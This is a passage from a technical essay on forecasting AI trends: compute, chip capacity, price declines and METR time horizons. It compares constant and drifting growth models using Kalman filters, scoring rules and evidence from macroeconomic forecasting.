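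The record for compute at a single site is also expected to stall and then jump, a pattern that any model of drifting growth would forecast poorly. In its June 2026 data, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and no other site to pass it until October 2027. Three planned sites would then raise the record to 3.7 million by January 2028. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page still listed Colossus 2 as the largest. A Kalman filter given only the record would lower its growth estimate during the 15 months without growth, then underpredict the record when it more than tripled in the next three months. A forecaster who knows the construction schedule would expect both the pause and the jump.

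Sales of new chips provide better evidence of a real change in growth. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimate that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Epoch AI estimates a factor of roughly 6 a year during the surge, which followed the release of ChatGPT and Nvidia's H100. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

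An earlier fit by Epoch AI put growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, because it averaged the surge with the slower growth that followed. A change in coverage may also have raised this estimate. The data include only Nvidia and Google until the end of 2023 and add AMD, Huawei and Amazon from the first quarter of 2024. In that quarter, the total rises from about 534,000 H100-equivalents to 925,000, of which the three added companies contribute 232,000. Without them, the rise would be 30% instead of 73%. They have 25% of that quarter's total in Epoch AI's table, although Epoch AI puts their share of production below 10% and therefore considers the effect on the growth rate minimal. If their share was also 25% before 2024, growth since 2022 would be about 3.0 times a year.

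Growth also depends on whether a series counts new chips or all chips in use. Suppose that the installed stock triples in one year, from 1 to 3, and that additions then grow by exactly 2.5 times a year:

| Year | Added during year | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock, times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 31.3 | 51.8 | 2.52 |

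A time-varying model fitted to the stock of chips would show a gradual slowdown, even though additions grow at a constant rate after the first year. Modeling additions and summing them is therefore better, as long as chips last long enough that retirements don't matter.

### When a new measure looks like faster growth

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6 times. Both figures cover the same chips. On the natural-log scale, the growth rates were 1.53 and 0.96. A forecaster who used peak speed until 2025 and agent capacity afterwards would therefore find a sharp acceleration when the measure changed.

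The two measures differ because running an agent depends on more than arithmetic. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian news report on the study, describes a test workload in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. Memory size, memory speed and the connections between chips matter a great deal for this workload. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has 8 times the capacity of its older H200, but only about 2.5 times the peak speed, judging by Epoch AI's sales data. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, accounts for 73% of the capacity to run agents but only 50% of peak speed.

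The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold growth estimate is 4.2 to 5.1, but it covers only uncertainty about chip shipments and hardware mix. In a test with the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half its calculated throughput. If the calculations are more accurate for older chips, actual growth was less than 4.6-fold.

Epoch AI expects growth in the stock of agent capacity to slow, and recent chip sales support this. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the stock grew 4.6-fold. If additions keep growing at 3.3 times a year, growth in the stock must fall towards that rate. Improvements in capacity per chip will probably be smaller too. Moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200 should raise it by about 2.2 times, compared with 8 times for the move from the H200 to the GB300. A model that treats changes in growth as random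 would assign about equal probabilities to a slowdown and an acceleration.

### Prices

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary more than any of the compute figures. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level and the benchmark. The median was a factor of 50 per year, or 200 using only data since January 2024. MIT FutureTech, a research group, estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

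| Price falls by, times a year | Growth rate g | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.61 | 157 days |
| 10 | −2.30 | 110 days |
| 50 | −3.91 | 65 days |
| 200 | −5.30 | 48 days |

Even the slowest of these price declines is almost twice as fast as the decline for DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest of all the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample. That sample is therefore a poor guide to AI prices.

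The difference between 50 and 200 could come from the age of the series rather than from an acceleration. The first model to reach a difficult benchmark score is usually large and expensive, and smaller models soon match it at a much lower price. If the price of every performance level falls by a factor of 100 in its first year and 5 in each later year, a level first reached three years ago has fallen by an average factor of 13.6 a year, while one reached a year ago has fallen by a factor of 100. As researchers add new benchmarks, the median rises, even though every price follows the same path. Before looking for drift, a forecaster should compare prices at the same age, for example by including the time since a model first reached each level in the regression.

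Changes in what companies sell can also cause breaks, as when a new range of small, cheap models cuts the lowest price for a given performance several-fold in a day. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, found that the price trends for given scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, departed from a straight line around May 2024. They suggest that cheap open models had forced sellers of proprietary models to lower their prices. For open models alone, prices fell much less, and at more similar rates across levels of performance. This suggests that part of the steep fall came from competition rather than better technology. Extrapolating that part is risky because competition can reduce profit margins only so far.

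The highest performance levels have the fewest data points. When a commenter asked about other benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues reported similar but much noisier results. One of those benchmarks had only two data points in the top group.

Price trends also depend on whether prices are measured per token or per task. In a price index that Zhu published in August 2026, the price per token falls faster in some periods and the price per task in others. The price per task equals the price per token times the number of tokens used, so its growth rate on the log scale is the sum of theirs. For example, if token prices fall by a factor of 10 in one year while models use three times as many tokens per task, the price per task falls by a factor of only 3.3. If token prices then fall by a factor of 3 in the next year and models use half as many tokens, the price per task falls by a factor of 6. Modelling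 token prices and token use separately makes it easier to see which one changed.

### Compute as a known cause of changing growth

Models with random drift allow growth to change but don't explain why it changes. If the cause is known and easier to forecast, a regression on it can do better. Whitfill and colleagues do this for METR's time horizons, using compute as the cause. Their model begins with two assumptions:

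horizon = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

C is training compute, E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and A measures the quality of algorithms. Better algorithms act like extra training compute. In the second equation, more experiments improve algorithms faster, but improvements get harder to find as A grows.

If E grows at a steady rate, growth in A settles at λ/β times that rate. If C and E also grow at the same rate, the model reduces to

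growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The estimates that Whitfill and colleagues cite are 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute on the log scale. Compute growth of 4 times a year then implies that horizons double just under every seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019. If compute growth halves, so does growth in horizons.

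To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models were trained with similar methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had used compute. But they call this evidence limited. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the largest models gained less than the fitted line predicted.

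The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, under which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress takes place after the slowdown begins. The results depend heavily on the assumption about γ. If each extra unit of compute gradually helps less, as the levelling-off among the largest models may suggest, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model has a much smaller effect. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

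The forecast's weakest point is that compute and horizons both grew at nearly constant rates over 2019–2025. The ratio of two constant growth rates is constant whether or not one causes the other. So the historical trends can't show what happens to horizons when compute growth slows, and the forecast depends mainly on the theory and the two model families.

Recent growth also fits the model poorly. METR's horizons have grown by 2.86 a year on the log scale since 2024. With a ratio of 0.89, that would have required compute to grow about 25-fold a year, but OpenAI's grew about 4-fold. Reasoning models may have raised the gain from each unit of compute. AI systems may also be speeding up research, which the model excludes by assuming that compute, not labour, limits progress in algorithms. METR's finding that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's acceleration also suggests that compute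 growth alone does not explain the recent trend.

### Letting the link to compute change

A time-varying coefficient keeps compute in the model without assuming that its effect is constant:

growth of horizon(t) = c(t) · growth of compute(t) + shock

c(t) = c(t−1) + w(t)

The Kalman filter estimates c the same way it estimates a drifting growth rate. Suppose c starts at 0.9 with a variance of 0.04 and drifts with a variance of 0.05 a year, and the shocks have a variance of 0.25. If compute quadruples in a year, it grows by 1.39 on the log scale, and the model predicts that horizons will grow by 1.25 on the same scale. If horizons instead grow by 2.86, the filter raises c to about 1.38.

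| | Horizon doubling time if compute grows 4 times a year | Horizon doubling time if compute grows 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| c stays at 0.9 | 6.7 months | 13.3 months |
| c rises to 1.38 | 4.4 months | 8.7 months |

The updated model incorporates the recent acceleration in horizon growth but still predicts that slower compute growth would slow it down. A local linear trend could reproduce the acceleration but would not account for the projected slowdown in compute.

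The drift in c needs a strong shrinkage prior, because if c can change freely, it becomes the ratio of the two growth rates in each period and compute explains nothing. Random errors in the compute data also usually pull the estimate of c towards zero. There are hardly any estimates of training compute since mid-2025, so a forecaster would have to rely on company-wide compute, which includes the compute used to serve customers.

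Future growth in compute is partly visible in advance because data centres take years to build, and Epoch AI believes it has identified most of the record-holding sites up to 2028. The leading companies also can't outgrow the chip supply indefinitely. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share was a quarter and their compute grows 4 times a year, they would need all of the world's stock in just under five years if it triples each year, or in about three years if it grows 2.5 times a year. Their growth must slow to that of the total supply by then, and probably well before, since other companies want chips too.

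## Forecast accuracy of fixed and time-varying growth rates

A model whose growth rate can drift fits past changes in growth better than a straight line does, but it may still forecast worse. It has more to estimate, and on a short series the extra estimation error can outweigh the benefit of a better fit. Which model forecasts better depends mostly on how much growth really changes. It also depends on whether the forecaster cares more about the central value or the range, because a drifting growth rate can improve the range while barely improving the central value.

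### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a central forecast is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones, so a single unexpected outcome can determine which forecasting method scores better.

A score for a predictive distribution also has to take its spread into account. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole distribution with the outcome:

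CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, and H(x) is 0 if x is below the actual outcome and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The CRPS has the same units as the series and equals the absolute error when the forecast has no spread. The log score penalises overconfidence more heavily. If the outcome of a normal forecast is four standard deviations from the centre instead of two, the log score's penalty for the miss quadruples, while the CRPS rises by a factor of about 2.4.

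These are the scores of two Kalman filter forecasts of the ECI for September 2026, when its actual value was 167. The settings are the same as before, with a shock variance of 9 and a starting guess of 4 points per half-year.

| | Constant growth (q = 0) | Drifting growth (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 162.9 | 164.0 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Absolute error | 4.1 | 3.0 |
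| Log score | −2.92 | −2.54 |
| CRPS | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Forecasts with a drifting growth rate scored better than those with a fixed rate on every measure. The difference of 0.38 in the log score means that they assigned about 1.5 times as much probability density to the actual outcome.

Interval coverage is a simpler check that counts how often the outcome falls inside the stated interval. A 95% interval should contain about 95% of outcomes, but a handful of forecasts is too few to check this. An interval that covers only 80% of outcomes still has a 33% chance of containing five out of five. Coverage also means little unless the interval's width is known, because a very wide interval would pass too.

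### Replaying the past

An expanding-window test fits each method to the data up to some date, forecasts the next period, records the error, then adds the new observation and repeats. Each forecast uses only earlier data, as a forecaster at the time would have had to. This is a much harder test than measuring how well a curve fits the data it was fitted to.

Information from after the forecast date can still leak into a forecast test. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so economists keep archives of old editions, called vintages, and give each method only the edition that existed on the forecast date. Tests using the ECI should do the same, because its scores change between editions and its scale depends on GPT-5, which did not exist in September 2024. Hindsight can also affect the choice of methods, since a forecaster who already knows that growth rose in 2024 will tend to test models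 that allow for it.

The half-year ECI data allow a small version of the test, with five forecasts for dates from September 2024 to September 2026. The test uses revised scores, so it slightly overstates the accuracy of every method.

| Method | RMSE, all five forecasts | RMSE without September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Latest score plus average past gain | 5.1 | 3.4 |
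| Kalman filter, q = 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Kalman filter, q = 1 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Kalman filter, q = 9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Latest score plus latest gain | 4.4 | 2.3 |

Most of the improvement over the least-squares line comes from starting at the latest score, which even the constant-growth methods do. Allowing drift adds much less. Moving from q = 0 to q = 1 lowers the RMSE by 0.3 points, and the average difference in squared error is 1.3 times its standard error. All six methods missed the September 2024 score by at least 7 points. With that forecast excluded, the methods that adapt fastest look best, but growth rose once in this period and stayed higher. A single large gain followed by a return to normal growth would have reversed the ranking.

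### When drift is worth modelling

We can learn more from theory than from five forecasts. Suppose that each gain equals the current growth rate plus a shock with variance σ², and that the growth rate changes by a random amount with variance q each period. A forecaster who assumes constant growth predicts that the next gain will equal the average of the last n gains.

The shocks contribute σ²/n to the variance of that average. Drift contributes the rest of the error, because the old gains come from periods when growth was different. The newest change in growth, which happens after the last observed gain, affects none of the n gains in the average, so the average misses all of it. The change before that affects only the latest gain, so the average misses (n − 1)/n of it, and so on back to the oldest change, of which the average misses 1/n. Adding up the squares gives

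variance of the error in next period's growth = σ²/n + q(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n)

The next gain also contains its own shock, which adds another σ² that no method can avoid. The mean squared forecast errors below assume σ² = 9 and seven past gains, which is how many the ECI series has once September 2026 is included. The filters here start with no information about growth.

| Forecast | True q = 0 | True q = 1 | True q = 9 |
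|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all gains | 10.3 | 13.1 | 36.0 |
| Kalman filter set to q = 1 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 28.2 |
| Kalman filter set to q = 9 | 13.0 | 14.2 | 23.6 |

Compared with the plain average, a correctly set filter cuts the mean squared error by only 4% if q is 1, but by 35% if q is 9. Assuming q = 1 when growth is in fact constant raises the error by 3.5%. A small allowance for drift is therefore a sensible precaution, because it adds little error if growth is steady and achieves more than half of the possible reduction if growth drifts a lot. A large allowance is a worse choice, because it raises the error by 27% when growth is constant and is still less accurate than the plain average when q is 1.

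Drift models have a larger advantage on longer series. With 20 past gains and q = 1, the filter's mean squared error is about 25% lower than that of the average of all gains (12.5 against 16.6), because most of those gains are out of date. Averaging only the last five gains achieves most of this improvement, with an error of 13.0, but choosing the right window takes the same knowledge as choosing q.

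The comparison depends on the forecast horizon. This table assumes seven past gains and q = 1. The last column gives the true coverage of a 95% interval that assumes constant growth and a known shock variance.

| Years ahead | Cut in mean squared error from the filter | True coverage of the constant-growth interval |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 4% | 92% |
| 2 | 7% | 83% |
| 4 | 7% | 74% |

Even four years ahead, the filter barely improves the central forecast, because no method can predict future changes in growth. It does improve the interval. The constant-growth interval misses the outcome about five times as often as it should.

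### The record in economics

Economists have run this comparison on far more data. In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Times Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1994) used 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993, including output, prices, employment and interest rates. They forecast each series one month ahead from its own past, then repeated the forecast with each of the other 75 series as a second predictor, for a total of 5,700 pairs. They compared 16 methods. Some used constant coefficients, which were estimated once, re-estimated every month on all the data, or re-estimated on a moving window of 10 or 20 years. The others were time-varying parameter models with four preset amounts of drift. Stock and Watson used data up to 1978 to set up the models and up to 180 later months to test them.

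One statistical test rejected constant coefficients in more than 70% of the pairs. But constant coefficients, estimated once or re-estimated on all the data, gave the most accurate forecasts in 57% of the pairs, while the two-variable drift models were most accurate in only 10%. The models with the most drift rarely forecast best. Adaptive methods performed about equally well whether or not a test had found instability, so detecting a past change is a poor guide to whether modelling it will improve forecasts.

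Stock and Watson found that models whose coefficients were estimated once in 1978 and never updated occasionally forecast very badly, while re-estimating the coefficients every month on all the data was usually best or close to it. The equivalent for an AI trend is to keep assuming constant growth but re-estimate the growth rate on all the data whenever a new score arrives.

They forecast only one month ahead, where drift matters least, and their models held volatility constant. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Structural Change*, D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2009) forecast US inflation, unemployment and the three-month interest rate up to three years ahead, for 1970 to 2007, using the data available at each date. Their main model predicts each variable from the recent past of all three, with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility. The table gives mean squared errors relative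 to a simple no-change forecast, averaged over the three variables, so a value below 1 means the model was more accurate than that forecast.

| Horizon | Constant coefficients, all past data | Constant coefficients, last ten years | Drifting coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| 2 years | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.72 |
| 3 years | 1.14 | 1.26 | 0.72 |

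This is the strongest evidence for drift among the economic studies, but most of the gain comes from inflation. At three years, drift cuts the relative error for inflation from 1.93 to 0.72 but raises it for unemployment from 0.47 to 0.59. The gain is also smaller in models that forecast each variable only from its own past, which is closer to how an AI trend is forecast. In those models, drift cuts the average error by about 6% at one quarter and by 12 to 14% at one to three years.

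The middle column shows forecasts that use only the last ten years of data, a crude way to allow for changing growth rates. At every horizon, these forecasts were less accurate than those that used all the data. This is a reason to be cautious about starting an AI trend line in 2024.

D'Agostino and colleagues used a prior that allowed very little drift, and an even tighter one gave almost the same average accuracy. They also discarded simulated coefficients that would have made the variables grow explosively. When they kept those draws, the drift model's average advantage over the no-change forecast at three years, the longest horizon, shrank from 28% to 5%. Most of that advantage therefore came from ruling out explosive growth, which supports damping or mean reversion in long-range AI forecasts.

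All of these results are for central forecasts. The evidence on predictive distributions is more consistently favourable, although it mostly concerns volatility. Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models with Alternative Specifications*, compared ways of modelling the size of shocks to output growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. They used real-time data to forecast up to two years ahead, starting in 1985 for the United States and 1990 for the United Kingdom. Standard stochastic volatility beat the alternatives, including versions with fat tails or occasional jumps, more clearly for whole distributions than for central forecasts.

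Their illustration shows why. A model that assumes constant volatility and is fitted to data from 1960 to 2005 would have given far too wide a range for 2006, because the previous two decades had been calm. The same kind of model fitted to data from 1985 to 2008 would have given too narrow a range for 2009. Either could still have given a reasonable central forecast.

Shrinkage priors have a more modest record. Huber and Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Dynamic shrinkage in time-varying parameter stochastic volatility in mean models*, tested them on inflation in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. One of their models is a version of Stock and Watson's 2007 model, in which inflation is a drifting trend plus temporary shocks. The table compares one-quarter-ahead forecasts under a weak prior and the horseshoe prior, with a forecast of no change in inflation as the benchmark.

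| | RMSE relative to benchmark, weak prior | RMSE relative to benchmark, horseshoe | Log score minus benchmark's, weak prior | Log score minus benchmark's, horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| United Kingdom | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Euro area | 0.86 | 0.84 | −0.29 | 0.13 |

The horseshoe prior improved the log score in all three economies, but it improved the central forecast substantially only in the United Kingdom. In a second model, which also lets volatility affect the level of inflation, it made the central forecasts slightly worse. Huber and Pfarrhofer conclude that the gains in accuracy are small on average and the losses are never large. They also tested Kowal and colleagues' time-varying extension of the horseshoe, which did no better overall than the ordinary version.

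The benchmark in this test is a no-change forecast of inflation, which puts all its weight on the latest quarter and is therefore the most adaptive method possible. Beating it shows that smoothing helps, but not that a drifting growth rate forecasts better than a constant one.

Economists also start with much more data. D'Agostino and colleagues used the first 32 quarters of their data only to set priors, and those eight years are more than twice the length of the whole half-year ECI series. If drift models needed that much prior data to do well on inflation, a forecaster with seven half-year gains should expect less from them.

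### Tests on AI data

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful forecasting test on AI series. It fitted eight curves to four measures of capability in an expanding window and scored their predictions mainly by RMSE over the following six months. The curves were a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that speed up at different rates. The last column of the table gives the number of separate six-month periods that fit between the first forecast and April 2026.

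| Measure | First forecast from | Best curve | Separate six-month periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Two separate lines | 3 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | January 2024 | Two separate lines | 4 |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Two separate lines | 3 |
| WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark | January 2025 | Single line | 2 |

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in the days between records so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. It also dropped observations in turn to see whether the best-performing trend changed. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so the test is stronger evidence that growth rose than it is for any particular rate.

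The winning model has an advantage over real forecasters because it fits a separate line to reasoning models. Nobody could have done this before any reasoning models existed, and it took time to learn that the distinction would matter. The five smooth curves can only speed up or stay straight, so the test could hardly reward a gradual slowdown. The test also scored only central forecasts and did not measure whether any curve gave a realistic range.

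WeirdML's result is a useful exception. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those that recent training has targeted. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the test might have missed a break there.

The fixed line did better in a test by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI's method. They extended a straight line from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, choosing that date because it was the worst possible moment for a fixed trend. The line still underestimated capabilities only slightly over the next year.

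In the same paper, Ho and colleagues estimated growth at 0.55 of their capability units a year and extrapolated to 4.4 units in October 2028. Converted to the ECI's scale using the paper's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, that is about 13 points a year, which implies a score of roughly 164 in September 2026. The actual score was 167. This fixed-trend forecast, published in advance, was therefore about 3 points too low after most of a year. The drifting-growth forecast in the earlier table missed by about as much from a starting point only six months before the outcome.

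Forecasters who reacted to every apparent acceleration would often be reacting to false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated capability data and tested a method for detecting when the growth rate at least doubles. With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If one period in five contains a real doubling and the method always detects it, only about 40% of its alarms would be genuine. On the actual data, they estimated that growth sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just below the method's threshold of two.

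Other comparisons measure how well curves fit past data, which can be misleading. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential trend, and the curve's growth had already begun to slow in June 2025. The paper presents this as a sign of how fragile exponential forecasts are and doesn't claim to offer a better forecast.

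The two errors aren't comparable, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. With squared errors in the horizon itself, the longest horizons almost entirely determine the fit. Missing a 200-minute horizon by 10% adds 400 to the squared error, whereas missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds only 4. The S-curve also had an extra parameter, and nobody had yet tested it on later models.

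METR's later results provide a rough test of this S-curve, which levels off at twice its value at the turning point in June 2025. METR measured a horizon of 320 minutes for an AI model released five months after that date. Even if the curve had already reached 320 minutes at the turning point, its ceiling would be under 11 hours. METR has since reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates are uncertain and the set of tasks has changed, but they are evidence against this curve. They don't rule out a slowdown that starts later. A second forecasting model in the paper, which gives reasoning its own S-curve, puts the turning point for reasoning in June 2026.

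A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results for individual tasks shows why fit to past data can't establish which growth curve will forecast best. It modelled ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The four models had almost the same predictive scores, but their forecasts diverged widely. The scores came from leaving out parts of the existing data and predicting them from the rest. This mostly tests interpolation, so curves that fit the past similarly will score equally well.

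### How many forecasts a fair test needs

None of these tests on AI data includes a model whose growth rate follows a random walk. The bent and accelerating curves let growth change, but each fixes the form of the change in advance. The evidence that growth rose in 2024 therefore does not yet show that a model with a drifting growth rate would have forecast the rise better.

In a fair test, researchers would choose the models, priors and scoring rule before seeing the results, and would use the edition of the index that existed on each forecast date. They would also include a constant-growth forecast that starts from the latest score, because otherwise they could mistake the benefit of a drift model's better starting point over a least-squares line for a benefit of drift itself. Each method would produce a full probability distribution, so that forecasts with realistic ranges could score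 better.

The half-year ECI series provides few independent tests of forecast accuracy. It has seven gains up to September 2026. Using the first two or three to set up the models leaves four or five separate half-year forecasts, and only one separate two-year forecast. Making two-year forecasts every six months would add little evidence, because neighbouring forecasts share three of their four half-years. Four-year forecasts, where allowing for drift should improve the interval most, cannot be tested on a series three and a half years long.

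METR's series goes back to 2019 but has few early data points. In the list that Ge and colleagues used, only 4 of the 15 record-setting models came out before mid-2023. The other 11 came out between November 2023 and November 2025.

Telling the two methods apart would take far more data than this. When q is 1 and each forecast uses seven past gains, the plain average's error equals the filter's error plus an independent extra error with variance 0.54. The difference between their squared errors averages 0.54 but has a standard deviation of 5.3. For the average difference to be twice its standard error, the test would need about 380 independent half-year forecasts, or 190 years of data. If q is 9, it would need about 40 forecasts.

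Pooling AI series would add few independent forecasts, because many of the same AI models appear in several of them. Older technologies are a more promising source of test data. A model with a drifting growth rate could be tested against Farmer and Lafond's constant-growth model on their thousands of cost forecasts, although the result would need adjusting for AI's faster growth.

Forecasters could also build a better record from now on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human review, lists the lack of resolved forecasts as a main weakness of the field. It recommends systematically comparing influential models' predictions with outcomes. This takes little work for trend forecasts, because a forecaster needs only to publish a distribution, the edition of the data and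 the code, and then leave them unchanged.

### Averaging as a hedge

If the data can't identify the best method, a forecaster can average several. For two forecasts whose errors have variances v₁ and v₂ and correlation ρ, the error of their simple average has variance

(v₁ + v₂ + 2ρ√(v₁v₂))/4

When the two variances are similar, this is smaller than both unless the errors are almost perfectly correlated.

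The earlier calculation with seven gains shows the benefit. Take the two most extreme forecasts, the plain average of all gains and the filter set to q = 9, and average them:

| Forecast | True q = 0 | True q = 1 | True q = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all gains | 10.3 | 13.1 | 36.0 |
| Kalman filter set to q = 9 | 13.0 | 14.2 | 23.6 |
| Equal mix of the two | 11.0 | 12.7 | 26.7 |

The mix never has the largest error. When q is 1, it has a smaller error than either component and comes within 1% of the error of a correctly set filter, even though neither component assumes the right amount of drift. In the small ECI test, an equal average of the filters with q = 0, 1 and 9 has an RMSE of 4.2, the same as each of the two better filters.

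Unequal weights could do better, but a short series gives little reason to choose them. With equal prior weights, including the gain to September 2026 changes the probabilities only slightly, from 25% to 19% for q = 0, from 40% to 44% for q = 1 and from 35% to 37% for q = 9. Weights based on past squared errors would be less stable, because the September 2024 forecast accounts for more than half of each filter's total.

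For a predictive distribution, the forecaster can average the probabilities themselves. The variance of the result is the average of the separate variances plus the variance of the central forecasts, so disagreement between the methods widens the range. Three of the earlier ECI forecasts for March 2028 give:

| Method | Central forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 177.8 | 7.3 |
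| Drifting growth, q = 1 | 182.4 | 10.3 |
| Recent growth rate, 10% chance of a break per half-year | 188.9 | 10.4 |
| Equal mix | 183.0 | 10.5 |

Disagreement between the models accounts for about a fifth of the combined forecast's variance. Publishing only the constant-growth forecast would make the range about 30% narrower and leave out the possibility that the growth rate changes.

Averaging forecasts does not remove an error that all the methods share. Every forecast for September 2024 was too low because nothing in the earlier scores indicated that reasoning models were coming, so any average of those forecasts would also have been too low. Averaging is therefore more useful when the forecasts use different information, such as a trend in benchmark scores and a model based on planned growth in compute.
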